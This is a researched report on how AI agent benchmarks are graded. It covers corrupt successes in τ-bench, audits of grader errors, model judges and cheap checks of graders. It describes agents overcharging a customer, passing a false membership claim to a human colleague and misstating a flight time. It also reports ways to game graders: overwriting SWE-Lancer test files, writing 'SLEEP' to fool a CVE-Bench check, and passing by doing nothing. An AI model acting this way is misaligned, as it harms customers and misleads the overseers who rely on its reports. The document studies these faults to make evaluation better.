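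If a trial passed the benchmark but failed any of the six, Cao and colleagues called it a "corrupt success". Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain:

| Agent | Retail: passed | Retail: passed without a violation | Airline: passed | Airline: passed without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
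| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

The extra criteria also changed the ranking. Mistral beat Kimi on the retail tasks by the benchmark's own measure but fell behind once violations counted.

Some of the violations would have harmed customers directly. In one passing trial, Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got the customer's consent and then charged $209. The final database still matched the benchmark's expected state. In another trial, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but still wrote "Gold member" in the summary it passed to a human colleague. The colleague could easily have paid compensation the customer was not entitled to. The trial passed because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged.

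Other agents passed by luck. In one trial, Mistral agreed to cancel a ticket, which the policy did not allow, but the conversation ended before it made the tool call. The trial passed because the correct result was an unchanged database.

GPT-5 handled the same request correctly but passed only by luck. It refused to cancel or change the ticket, then offered the customer a new booking for $186, which the policy allows. The model playing the customer accepted, but its message also included the signal to end the conversation, so GPT-5 never made the booking. If it had, the trial would have failed, because the benchmark wrongly treated any change to the database as an error.

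An agent can also reach the correct result inefficiently. Kimi spent much of one 47-turn conversation discussing the wrong booking before the customer corrected it. It eventually changed the right flight and passed. Slowness alone shouldn't fail an agent, but it matters to a business that pays for each token and to a customer who has to keep typing.

### How much of this was procedure?

Cao and colleagues define procedure broadly, as everything the agent does and says and whether these are consistent with each other. Four of their six criteria mainly concern what the agent told the customer or whether it followed the customer's wishes, so the finding does not mean that 27% to 78% of successes broke the company's procedures.

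The paper's manual review of all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. Policy compliance, the criterion closest to the ordinary meaning of following procedure, accounted for 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Based on the paper's counts of each kind of case, about 11% of GPT-5's airline successes had a policy-compliance violation, as did about 15% of Kimi's and just under 30% of Mistral's. Counting all six criteria, the figures are 27%, 38% and 78%. Even the policy-compliance figures include some offers that the agent never carried out and unnecessary transfers to human staff.

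The false statements still matter. Kimi told one customer that an 11 pm flight left at 5 pm. This is arguably a bad result rather than a bad process, since information is part of what a customer-service agent produces. Much of the study is therefore evidence that τ-bench defines results too narrowly. A grader could catch the wrong departure time by checking the agent's messages for accuracy, without specifying which steps the agent should have taken.

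The all-or-nothing rule gives every violation the same weight, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Charging $209 instead of $69 disqualifies a trial, and so does a much smaller omission. One of Kimi's violations was failing to mention that a customer could change cabin when it told them that basic economy tickets could not be modified. A different grader failed Opus 4.5 for using this same exception.

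Some violations may also come from faults in the benchmark. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. The excluded tasks include some whose answer keys contradict the policy, for instance by requiring cancellations that the policy forbids, so an agent can pass them only by breaking the rules.

Other studies, using different definitions, have reported even higher rates. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used a language model to extract rules from agents' instructions and checked transcripts against those rules. Agents broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of the 58 trials with a perfect score on τ²-bench. The most common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. The airline's instructions forbid this, but a customer would hardly notice.

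Their system also predicts a plan for each task and penalises agents that depart from it. In one trial, a customer asked the agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right two, but it lost marks for not looking them up again afterwards and for telling the customer that the itinerary "now makes more sense". Sharma and colleagues defend the second lookup because a tool call can fail without an error message. That is a good reason to recommend the step, but the database showed that both cancellations had worked.

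*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the law, with 120 tasks that cover six regulated fields, including banking and healthcare, and 53 rules drawn from regulatory material. In one task, a customer reports an unauthorised payment. If the bank needs written confirmation, US regulations require it to tell the customer so, and to give the address, when the customer first reports the error. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gives this notice.

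Seven models produced the correct result in 69.3% of 840 trials, but only 13.8% of trials also met all the process requirements. So the models broke at least one requirement in 80.1% of the trials with a correct result. These requirements are much easier to justify than a rule about message format. The rate is not an estimate for customer service in general, because Yu and colleagues built the tasks around the rules, and a single failed requirement of any severity fails the whole trial. They also caution that a failed check is not a legal finding.

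### Required steps and expected routes

These disagreements are easier to settle if the designer separates required steps from steps that are only the expected route. To classify a step, the designer can imagine two trials with the same final database and the same messages to the customer, differing only in whether the agent took the step. If the shop would still object to the trial without it, the step is required.

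The identity check is a requirement under this test because it protects the shop against impostors. Skipping it is wrong even when the customer turns out to be genuine. Reading the refund policy is expected but not required. The shop would have no reason to object if an agent that already had the policy in its instructions refunded the right amount without opening the document.

Required steps usually come from a law, a company policy, a safety rule or the user's instructions. The agent must be able to find out what they are, as with anything else the grader checks. But not every written rule is important enough to decide the verdict. A company may want its agent not to send a message and call a tool in the same turn, but prefer to record violations separately rather than count each as a failed refund.

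The check should require no more than the requirement does. For the refund, code can find the refund call in the transcript and look for a successful identity verification of the same customer at any earlier point. The agent can make other calls before, between or after these two. A check that looked only for the identity tool's name would pass an agent that verified the wrong customer, ignored a failed verification or verified the customer after paying the refund.

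Anthropic's examples show how easily the two kinds of step get mixed. Its sample grader for a refund requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and limits the refund to $100, which are plausible company rules. The one for a coding task requires calls to tools that read a file, edit a file and run the tests, so an agent that did all of this through a command line could fix the bug and still fail. Anthropic says the samples are meant to show the full range of graders, and that coding evaluations in practice usually rely on tests of the code and a rubric for its quality.

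Anthropic recommends partial credit, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps a team see progress, but it becomes risky if points for the result can make up for a missed requirement. If the correct refund is worth 80 points, the identity check is worth 20 and the pass mark is 75, an agent that issues the correct refund without checking the customer's identity passes. A designer can avoid this by making each requirement a condition of passing and using points only for qualities that the shop would trade off.

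### Checking a required step as a result

Some steps leave a record in the environment, which a grader can check as part of the outcome. In Anthropic's sample coding task, the agent must fix a bug that lets people log in with an empty password. One grader checks the security log for an entry showing that the system blocked a login attempt.

The shop could do the same with an audit log. Each time a customer passes the identity check, the shop's software would write an entry with the customer's account and the time. The grader would look for a $40 refund and an earlier entry for the same account. The agent could pass whether it verified the customer with a text message, a security question or another agent. The agent must not be able to write to the log itself, or it could create the entry without doing the check.

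The designer can also write a task in which skipping a required step, such as checking a customer's identity, leads to a bad result. If the person asking for a refund is an impostor, the correct outcome is no refund, and a simple database check will catch an agent that pays without checking. The suite also needs genuine customers, or an agent could pass by refusing everyone.

A third option is to build the requirement into the tools. In the standard version of CXBench, the agent can only prepare a draft, and the software submits it after the customer has confirmed the details. But this test cannot show whether the agent would have asked for confirmation without that control, which matters if the real product lacks it. Yu and colleagues also provide a version in which the agent submits directly.

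Some rules depend on facts that neither the agent nor someone reading the transcript can see. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents a benchmark of such cases, in which an action looks appropriate but breaks company policy because of hidden information. For example, an agent might refund an account under investigation for fraud because its tools do not show the investigation. A grader with access to the full database can detect the violation. The agent may not deserve blame, since it had no way to know, and the finding may be more useful as evidence that it needs better tools.

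Other requirements leave no trace outside the conversation, such as explaining a customer's rights without making misleading promises. Code can still check many rules from the transcript alone. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) encodes 37 rules from τ²-bench policies that code can check using tool names, the values passed to the tools and the order of the calls. It leaves out rules that depend on facts in the database, and its checks cannot assess the meaning of what an agent writes. Assessing meaning requires a model judge or a person, whose reliability must be evaluated separately.

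### Why diagnosis needs the steps

A step that shouldn't affect an agent's grade can still help explain it. Suppose the refund agent's pass rate falls from 90% to 80% after the shop switches to a new model. The database check identifies the wrong refunds but not their cause. The transcripts might show that the old model nearly always looked up the order, while the new one does so in only 70% of trials and takes the refund amount from the customer's message in the rest. The team could then work on the missing lookups, though it would be a mistake to fail every trial without one.

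Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe the same problem from their work on coding agents at Google. Developers run a large benchmark such as Terminal-Bench, see the score move by a few points and can't tell why. Mullen and Gunderman recommend adding behavioural evaluations, which are small tests of single, observable actions. Such a test might check whether an agent asks a question when a request is unclear, or runs the validator after editing a build file. In their sample test, the agent gets a question about the weather in Mountain View, California, and passes if it uses web search, whatever answer it gives.

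They advise starting from a recent mistake, such as an agent declaring a task finished without running the tests, and checking for the one action it missed. A strict check suits a simple task with one best solution. For more complex tasks, they warn against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools, much as Anthropic does, and suggest judging more loosely whether the agent solved the problem safely. They also prefer to track pass rates over batches of trials rather than block a software change because of one failure, which may be due to chance.

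These tests can mislead a team that treats them as the goal. For instance, an agent that runs the validator may still ignore its output. Mullen and Gunderman present behavioural evaluations as a complement to large benchmarks, which show whether the agent can finish the whole job. They argue from experience and give no figures for how much faster teams find faults this way.

*Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, also advises benchmark developers to use process measures alongside outcome measures. It introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for designing and reporting benchmarks, and applies it to ten widely used ones. The two kinds of measure are most informative when reported separately. In the trials run by Yu and colleagues, agents completed the customer's request correctly 69.3% of the time but passed on both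 result and process only 13.8% of the time. Most of the failures came from missed disclosures, consents and other required steps. Readers who saw only the 13.8% might have concluded that the agents could rarely do the work.

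## How do graders check results, and how often are they wrong?

A result grader compares what the agent left behind with a description of a correct result. The description can be a set of tests, a finished database, a piece of text or a script that inspects files and settings. None of these covers every possible correct or incorrect result, and audits since 2025 have found errors in most of the benchmarks they examined.

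### Four ways of checking a result

Coding benchmarks check the agent's program by running it. A unit test calls a single function with chosen inputs and checks what it returns. An end-to-end test runs through a complete task in the program, such as logging in, putting a lamp in the basket and paying for it. End-to-end tests are closer to what users care about, but they are more often flaky, meaning the same code passes one time and fails the next, perhaps because a page loaded slowly.

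A fuzz test runs the agent's program and a reference program on the same random inputs and compares their outputs. It misses errors that those inputs don't trigger. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a common machine learning function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If all the random inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

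Customer-service benchmarks usually compare the database after the agent finishes with the expected one. For each τ-bench task, the designer lists the database-changing tool calls in a correct solution, and these determine the expected final state. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much two options would save. The agent passes if the return is its only change to the database and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

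This works only if each task has a single correct final state. If the customer's instructions don't say which card should receive the refund, the simulated customer may name a different card in each trial, and the grader will reject some correct results. Yao and colleagues, who built τ-bench, dealt with this by running a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each draft task, reading the transcript, clarifying the instructions and trying again. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates. They also acknowledged that an agent can pass a task despite breaking a rule.

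The check for "54.04" uses string matching. A strict version requires the whole answer to equal the expected text, so it rejects harmless variations such as "about $54.04". A looser version accepts any answer that contains the expected text, including "you will not save $54.04", and an agent can pass it by listing every possible answer. Numbers need a tolerance. The CORE-Bench grader rejected "96.12", which differed from the expected value by only about 0.005%.

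To grade agents that operate a computer through its screen, designers write a script for each task to check the result. Anthropic notes that the scripts in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, inspect files, application settings, database contents and properties of on-screen elements. WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, checks that an order exists in the shop's records, not just that a confirmation page appeared.

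*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 trials that five computer-use benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models reviewed every trial, and two groups of people independently reviewed the 74 on which the models disagreed, plus 30 others. The audit concluded that 10.7% of the failures were correct solutions and another 4.7% came from broken tasks. In one WebArena trial, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the answer wrong. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

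Dong and colleagues checked 24 failure verdicts from WorkArena, whose scripts read particular fields in business software, and found none that were wrong. That sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 10%, and because they checked only failures, they could not have found any false passes.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, looked for both false passes and false fails. They had an AI agent read the grading scripts for 82 public tasks in Agents' Last Exam and propose solutions that the scripts would misjudge, then ran some of these solutions. They confirmed that the script accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one in 27 of the 82 tasks. One script checks a data-processing job by comparing five totals. It gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer", because the totals stay the same. Another checks for five text patterns in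 the agent's statistical code, and it passed a solution that used random numbers in place of patients' survival times. The true number of faulty scripts may well be higher than 27, because 31 of the 70 solutions they ran gave no clear result.

### From checks to a score

τ-bench scores all or nothing. It gives 0 or 1 for the database and 0 or 1 for the required information, and multiplies the two. SWE-bench has the same kind of rule, since one failed test fails the trial. This suits work that is useless unless it is complete, but it also means that small errors in the checks add up. Suppose a grader makes 20 independent checks and each wrongly rejects 1% of correct solutions. The grader as a whole will reject about 18% of them (1 − 0.99²⁰).

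Partial credit is more lenient, but scoring by the share of tests passed can reward an agent for doing nothing. If a SWE-bench task has two fail-to-pass tests and 48 pass-to-pass tests, the untouched code already passes the 48, so an agent that did nothing would score 96%. The designer can avoid this by giving points only for tests that fail at the start, and only if all the other tests still pass.

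Weighted scores, and hybrids that require some checks and weight the rest, reflect someone's opinion of what matters. Trials that fail in quite different ways can also get the same total, so it helps to keep the result of each check. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), a revision of Datacurve's coding benchmark, still reports pass or fail for each trial but now records the result of every test by name.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

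Zhu and colleagues built their checklist around two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. A refund task fails this condition if an agent can complete it by copying the answer from a leftover file. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded. A grader that accepts only "40 dollars" fails this condition because it rejects "$40", which is also correct.

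They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD and MLE-bench, which cover software, databases and machine learning; Cybench, for computer security; GAIA, for general assistance; and τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, for work in simulated environments. Seven broke the condition of task validity, seven broke outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Zhu and colleagues then ran experiments to measure how much some of the faults mattered:

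| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An idle agent scores 38% |
| KernelBench | Random inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty answers | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after the scripts were written | One agent's score 28 points too low |
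| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | A score of 100% is possible without solving anything |

In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that sends only empty replies passes these tasks because it leaves the database unchanged. It scores 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, and 6% on the retail tasks.

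In KernelBench, agents write small programs that run on graphics chips, and the grader is a fuzz test, which runs each program on random inputs. Many of the programs that passed would have failed on data of a different size or arrangement. This made the score 31 points too high for one published collection of such programs, and the error may be larger or smaller for other agents.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites that have known security holes. One kind of attack makes the database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, so that the attacker can read the data from the delays. The grader looked for the pause command, `SLEEP`, in the database log. An agent could therefore pass by putting the word anywhere in its request, even if the database never executed it, and this inflated scores by 32.5%. Another kind of attack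 tricks the website into contacting a forbidden server. Agents passed this test so consistently that Zhu and colleagues became suspicious and found that the agents could contact the server directly. Blocking this route lowered success rates by 10%.

OSWorld and τ-bench still had grading errors after they were revised. Dong and colleagues audited trials from OSWorld-Verified, the revised edition of OSWorld, and found that eight of the 57 graded as failures were correct solutions. The τ-bench loophole remains in the second version, τ²-bench, where Zhang and colleagues found 23 airline tasks that give full marks for doing nothing.

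### How grading errors distort a score

Let *p* be the share of trials in which the agent really succeeds. Let *f* be the false-fail rate, the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and *g* the false-pass rate, the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The reported score is made up of the correct solutions that survive grading and the wrong ones that slip through:

observed score = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*

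With *f* at 20% and *g* at 5%, scores change as follows:

| True success rate | Observed score |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 100% | 80% |

Weak agents look slightly better than they are, and strong agents look worse. The measured difference between two agents is the true difference multiplied by 1 − *f* − *g*, in this case 0.75. Two agents that are really 20 points apart appear 15 points apart, so an evaluator needs about 1.8 times as many trials to detect the gap with the same confidence.

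Grading errors don't change the ranking of agents if *f* and *g* are the same for every agent, but these rates can differ. Suppose agent A actually succeeds in 70% of trials and agent B in 65%, but the grader rejects 25% of A's correct solutions because of A's unusual style, and only 10% of B's. If *g* is 5% for both, A scores 54% and B scores about 60%.

If both rates are known, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate: *p* = (observed score − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*). CORE-Bench gives an idea of how large *f* can get. If faults in the grader and tasks explained all of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95%, and there were no false passes, *f* would have been 56%. The freer harness presumably accounts for some of the gain, so the real figure was probably lower.

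Audits seldom report *f* and *g* directly. The 10.7% from Dong and colleagues is a share of recorded failures, not of correct solutions. At that rate, an agent with an observed score of 60% would have false fails in about 4.3% of all trials. Its true rate would be 64.3%, and *f* would be just under 7%.

Some audits count faulty tasks instead. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. For each suspicious test, an AI agent wrote a fix that followed the instruction but differed from the original fix in the detail the test seemed to require. In 1,091 tasks, or 48%, the tests rejected such a fix. This does not make *f* 48%, because the auditing agents were looking for fixes the tests would reject, and an ordinary agent might rarely write the same ones. The audit also relied on a model to judge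 whether each alternative fix was reasonable.

### Datacurve's audit, and audits of Datacurve

In May 2026 Datacurve, which sells data for training AI models, published error rates for the graders of SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026) describes the method. Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random and ran ten model configurations three times on each, for 900 trials. A model judge independently decided whether each solution worked. Measured against the judge's verdicts, the graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

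VentureBeat's wording suggests that these are *g* and *f*, the shares of wrong and of correct solutions that the graders misjudged. But Datacurve's own phrase, "8% false positives and 25% false negatives", could equally refer to shares of all trials. In that case the graders misjudged almost a third of all trials, compared with about a sixth on the first reading if half the solutions were correct. The readings differ less in their effect on a typical score. An observed 50% would correspond to a true rate of about 61% on the first reading and 65.5% on the second.

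On either reading, the figures measure disagreement between a grader and a model judge, and some of the mistakes will be the judge's. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), the write-up of a talk by a Datacurve engineer, notes that the company's later technical report calls them disagreement and not a true error rate. The figures also come from only 30 tasks. The 900 trials add less information than their number suggests, because a test that is unfair to one agent tends to be unfair to all of them. If the grader were wrong on either all or none of a task's trials, the 24% would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. OpenAI's audits nevertheless support the broader conclusion that SWE-bench Pro rejects a good deal of correct work.

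Datacurve used the figures to introduce a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 original tasks from 91 open-source projects, and its hand-written graders check how the program behaves rather than how the agent wrote it. The same judge disagreed with these graders far less often, at 0.3% for false passes and 1.1% for false fails. Three outside groups have since examined DeepSWE and found more grading errors than the judge did.

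Within days of DeepSWE's release, Kim made the simplest check by running each task's reference solution through its grader (*Auditing DeepSWE*, 2026). Four of the 113 solutions failed, and failed again when Kim ran them one at a time. The cause could be a broken task, a flaky test or a change in outside software that the task depends on. Datacurve's June revision removed flaky tests and fixed problems with changing dependencies. Datacurve ran ten configurations on both versions, and eight of their scores changed by less than four points, though Gemini 3.5 Flash gained nine.

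Zhang and colleagues tested whether DeepSWE's graders detect missing work by removing one block of changed lines at a time from each reference solution. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution got full marks. The researchers consider DeepSWE's graders the strongest of those they examined. Not every missing block would matter much to a user, but this result is hard to reconcile with a false-pass rate of 0.3%.

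A much larger audit went through solutions that agents had really produced. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, who are not the team behind τ-bench, had an AI agent study each passing solution and write new tests for requirements that it seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the agent's solution failed it. A second AI agent then checked that the instruction really asked for the behaviour in question. Over five benchmarks, 34.4% of 4,487 passing solutions failed a valid new test. The three largest benchmarks compare as follows:

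| Benchmark | Passing solutions that failed a new test | Success rate before | Success rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

By this standard, false passes make up about 20% of DeepSWE trials. This differs from Datacurve's figure partly because the standard is strict. One rejected solution added a way to assign values to every second or third item of a list, or to the items in reverse order. It passed the official tests but failed when a list was assigned to itself in reverse. The instruction covers that case, though many programmers would have accepted the solution and fixed the bug later. Longer tasks also have more requirements to miss, which may explain why false passes are more common in DeepSWE than in SWE-bench Verified.

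Wrong solutions are also harder to distinguish from vague instructions than the percentages suggest. In a simpler version of the audit, the TestJack team reused the tests written for one solution on all the others for the same task. The full audit confirmed only about half of the resulting rejections, a discrepancy the team attributes mainly to underspecified instructions. Still, the evidence from both Zhang's group and TestJack suggests that DeepSWE's graders accept a substantial amount of incomplete work. They probably reject correct work less often than SWE-bench Pro's graders do, as Datacurve intended, but neither audit measured how often DeepSWE's graders make that error.

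### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can meet every stated requirement and still be unwanted. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study in which maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed agents' solutions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests.

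Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either, and they sometimes reject human-written changes that the project adopted. METR had them review such changes too and used the results to correct for this, so the finding of roughly one half already includes the correction. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, the automated score and the maintainers' acceptance rate differed by an average of 24 percentage points. Maintainers rejected some solutions for poor code quality or for breaking other parts of the program, but The Decoder stresses that many solutions did not fix the problem.

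Not every rejection was a false pass. Some were for untidy code, which SWE-bench was not designed to measure. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise the work, so METR does not present the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the proportion may differ for current ones. Still, the maintainers' verdict is the more useful measure for a manager who wants to know how much work an agent will save.

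Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, from October 2026, is designed to measure that verdict. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) explains that FrontierCode combines tests with rubrics for maintainability and for the standards of the existing code. The tests check whether the change works, and the rubrics cover what a reviewer would complain about, such as a copied function or a style that doesn't match the project's. In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, about half of what the earlier Fable 5 scored on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so the gap can't be attributed to the stricter standard alone. A drawback of this approach is that part of the score now depends on how well a grader applies a rubric.

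### Cheap checks of a grader

Many of the faults in this section would have come to light if someone had given the grader a few solutions whose correct verdict was already known, as Pigott did for ExpertCrowd-SWE. For the task of refunding one $40 lamp, a designer could try these:

- *The reference solution* must pass.
- *Doing nothing* must fail.
- *A false claim*, in which the agent says it has refunded $40 but has not, must fail.
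- *Near misses*, such as a refund of $41 or a refund for the other lamp, must fail.
- *A harmless variation*, such as the correct refund after an unnecessary look-up, must pass.

Running the reference solutions is so cheap that there is little reason to skip it. Kim checked all of DeepSWE in under an hour for less than a dollar, without using a model. On the first run, the reference solutions failed on all 113 tasks. Kim reasoned that one shared fault was much more likely than 113 separate defects, and found that the computer running the tests was missing a component.

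Zhang and colleagues automatically generated near misses for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench by leaving out a step of the reference solution or changing one value slightly. The grader rejected every near miss in 89 tasks. In another 33, it rejected an agent that did nothing but rejected only 53% of the near misses on average. It never rejected a harmless variation. If a suite's reference solutions are written as tool calls, a short program can generate all of these cases.

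When tests accept a deliberately damaged solution, someone has to inspect it, because the damage does not always make the solution wrong. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues cut short or corrupted the results of reference solutions in 133 ways, and the official tests accepted 44 of them. Thirty-four of these still met every requirement, for instance because the deleted line only printed a message. The other ten, across six tasks, were false passes. Each case is also worth running several times, because two SWE-bench Verified tasks gave different verdicts on identical code.

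False fails are easy to mistake for an agent's failures. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a suite in which agents rebuild defunct software. The suite's developers found 28 defects in their graders, of which 24 caused false fails and two caused false passes. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model. One useful warning sign was that several independently written solutions agreed with each other but not with the expected answer. This was a reason to recheck the expected answer, though the models may have shared a misunderstanding.

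Which kind of error people find more often depends partly on where they look. Those developers mostly started from unexpected failures, so they were bound to find false fails. Zhang and colleagues had an AI agent read the graders' code for Agents' Last Exam, and it found about three times as many ways for a grader to be too lenient as too strict.

A grader can pass all these checks and still make mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues deleted one line from the reference solutions of SWE-bench Verified, the tests rejected the altered solution in every task with stable verdicts. Yet the TestJack audit found that 7.6% of passing solutions on the same benchmark violated a requirement. Agents' mistakes are often subtler than a missing line, and their own past trials are the best source of realistic wrong answers.

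## How are transcripts graded, and can the graders be trusted?

In one trial that Cao and colleagues examined, Mistral's model, acting as an airline's agent, quoted a customer $69 and then charged $209. The airline's database can show the charge but not the quote, so a grader has to read the transcript to catch the discrepancy. Code can check some of a transcript, but a person or a model judge has to check the rest.

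### What code can measure

The easiest things to measure in a transcript are the number of turns, tool calls and tokens the agent used, and how long the customer waited for a reply. In its sample evaluations, Anthropic lists these measurements separately from the graders that decide whether a trial passes. Separating them is usually sensible, because a long trial costs more but may still be good.

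Even a simple count from a transcript depends on how its unit is defined. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated personal computer and counted each executed action as a step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both averaged 45.8 steps per task, but GPT-5.5 could carry out several actions each time the harness called it, while the Claude models carried out one. The harness therefore probably called GPT-5.5 fewer times per task.

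Code can also look for forbidden actions. If an agent issues refunds only through a refund tool, a few lines of code will find every refund above a $100 limit. Forbidden actions are much harder to find when the agent has a command line, because it can delete a file, for example, with any of several commands or with a script. It is then safer to check the effect, such as whether the file still exists, or to have the environment log deletions.

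A program can partly check some questions that seem to depend on meaning. It could extract every dollar amount from the agent's messages and compare the last one before the charge with the amount charged. This would have flagged the $69 quote. It would also flag some trials where the agent quoted the right price, for instance if the agent had just mentioned a $30 baggage fee, so a person or a model should review the flagged trials. It is harder to write a rule for whether the customer agreed to the price or got a clear answer to a question.

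### How to build a model judge

MyPCBench, a good example of a current design, has 184 tasks set on one fictional user's computer, with 17 imitation web applications for banking, email, travel and so on. In one task, the user asks the agent to check that a friend is in a chat app's contacts, then send the friend $100 with a note.

Each task has a rubric of 3 to 13 items, 6.5 on average. A rubric for the payment could have separate items for whether the agent checked the contacts, sent $100 to the right person and added a note. A coding agent drafted the rubrics. At least two of the researchers then reviewed each task and checked that screenshots were enough to grade every item.

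The judge, a small Gemini model, grades one item per call. It receives:

- the user's request, as context only;
- the one item it has to grade;
- a list of everything the agent did, with one line per step;
- the screenshots from the trial, in order.

The judge is told to ignore all other requirements and rely on what the screenshots and actions show. An item fails if a website blocked the agent, or if the agent met the requirement but later undid its own work. The judge writes out its reasoning, citing particular steps, and ends with "success" or "failure". The items have different weights, and Jang and colleagues report both the weighted score and the share of tasks in which every item passed. Claude Opus 4.6 had a weighted score of 81.8% but passed every item in only 55.4% of the tasks.

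If a judge gives one overall mark, a polite and fluent agent may get credit for a payment it never made. Splitting the rubric into separate items helps prevent this, and it lets a reviewer see which verdict was wrong and fix the wording of that item. Anthropic likewise recommends a separate judge for each dimension of quality. The drawback is that grading one agent on the whole benchmark takes 1,191 calls, each with up to 100 screenshots.

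The judge's accuracy is limited by the evidence it sees. MyPCBench takes one screenshot per turn, but GPT-5.5 performed about half of its actions through a command line, where the effects may never appear on the screen. Checking the bank's database would be a more reliable way to verify a payment than looking at screenshots. Anthropic generally advises grading with code where possible and with a model where necessary.

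MyPCBench leaves out two common safeguards. One is an "unknown" verdict, which Anthropic suggests allowing so that the judge doesn't invent an answer when evidence is missing. An evaluator should count these verdicts separately from failures and have a person review some of them, since a large number usually means that the judge isn't getting the evidence it needs.

The other is a majority vote. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Real judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller and can be negative. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which a panel of three models agreed with human graders less than a single GPT-4o-mini did.

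Asking the judge to quote the passage that supports its verdict also helps, because code can check whether the passage exists. Caban had three language models read 55 research papers and quote evidence for their answers. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper. This check is an easy way to choose verdicts for review, although a missing quotation doesn't prove that the verdict is wrong.

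### Calibration against human labels

To measure a judge's accuracy, an evaluator has people grade a sample of the same trials without seeing the judge's verdicts. Ideally, two people grade each trial independently and then discuss their disagreements. If they often disagree, the evaluator needs to improve the rubric before counting the judge's differences from the human grades as errors.

The sample should include both trials that the judge passed and trials that it failed. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed only the trials that GPT-5 had flagged, so they could confirm the violations it found but not discover any it missed.

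The usual summary is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the people agree, and it can be very misleading. Suppose that people and a judge each grade 100 trials on whether the airline's agent stated the full price before charging the customer:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People: pass | 88 | 4 | 92 |
| People: fail | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

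They agree on 90 of the 100 trials. But the agent usually states the price, so two graders who handed out passes at random, at these rates, would agree most of the time too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

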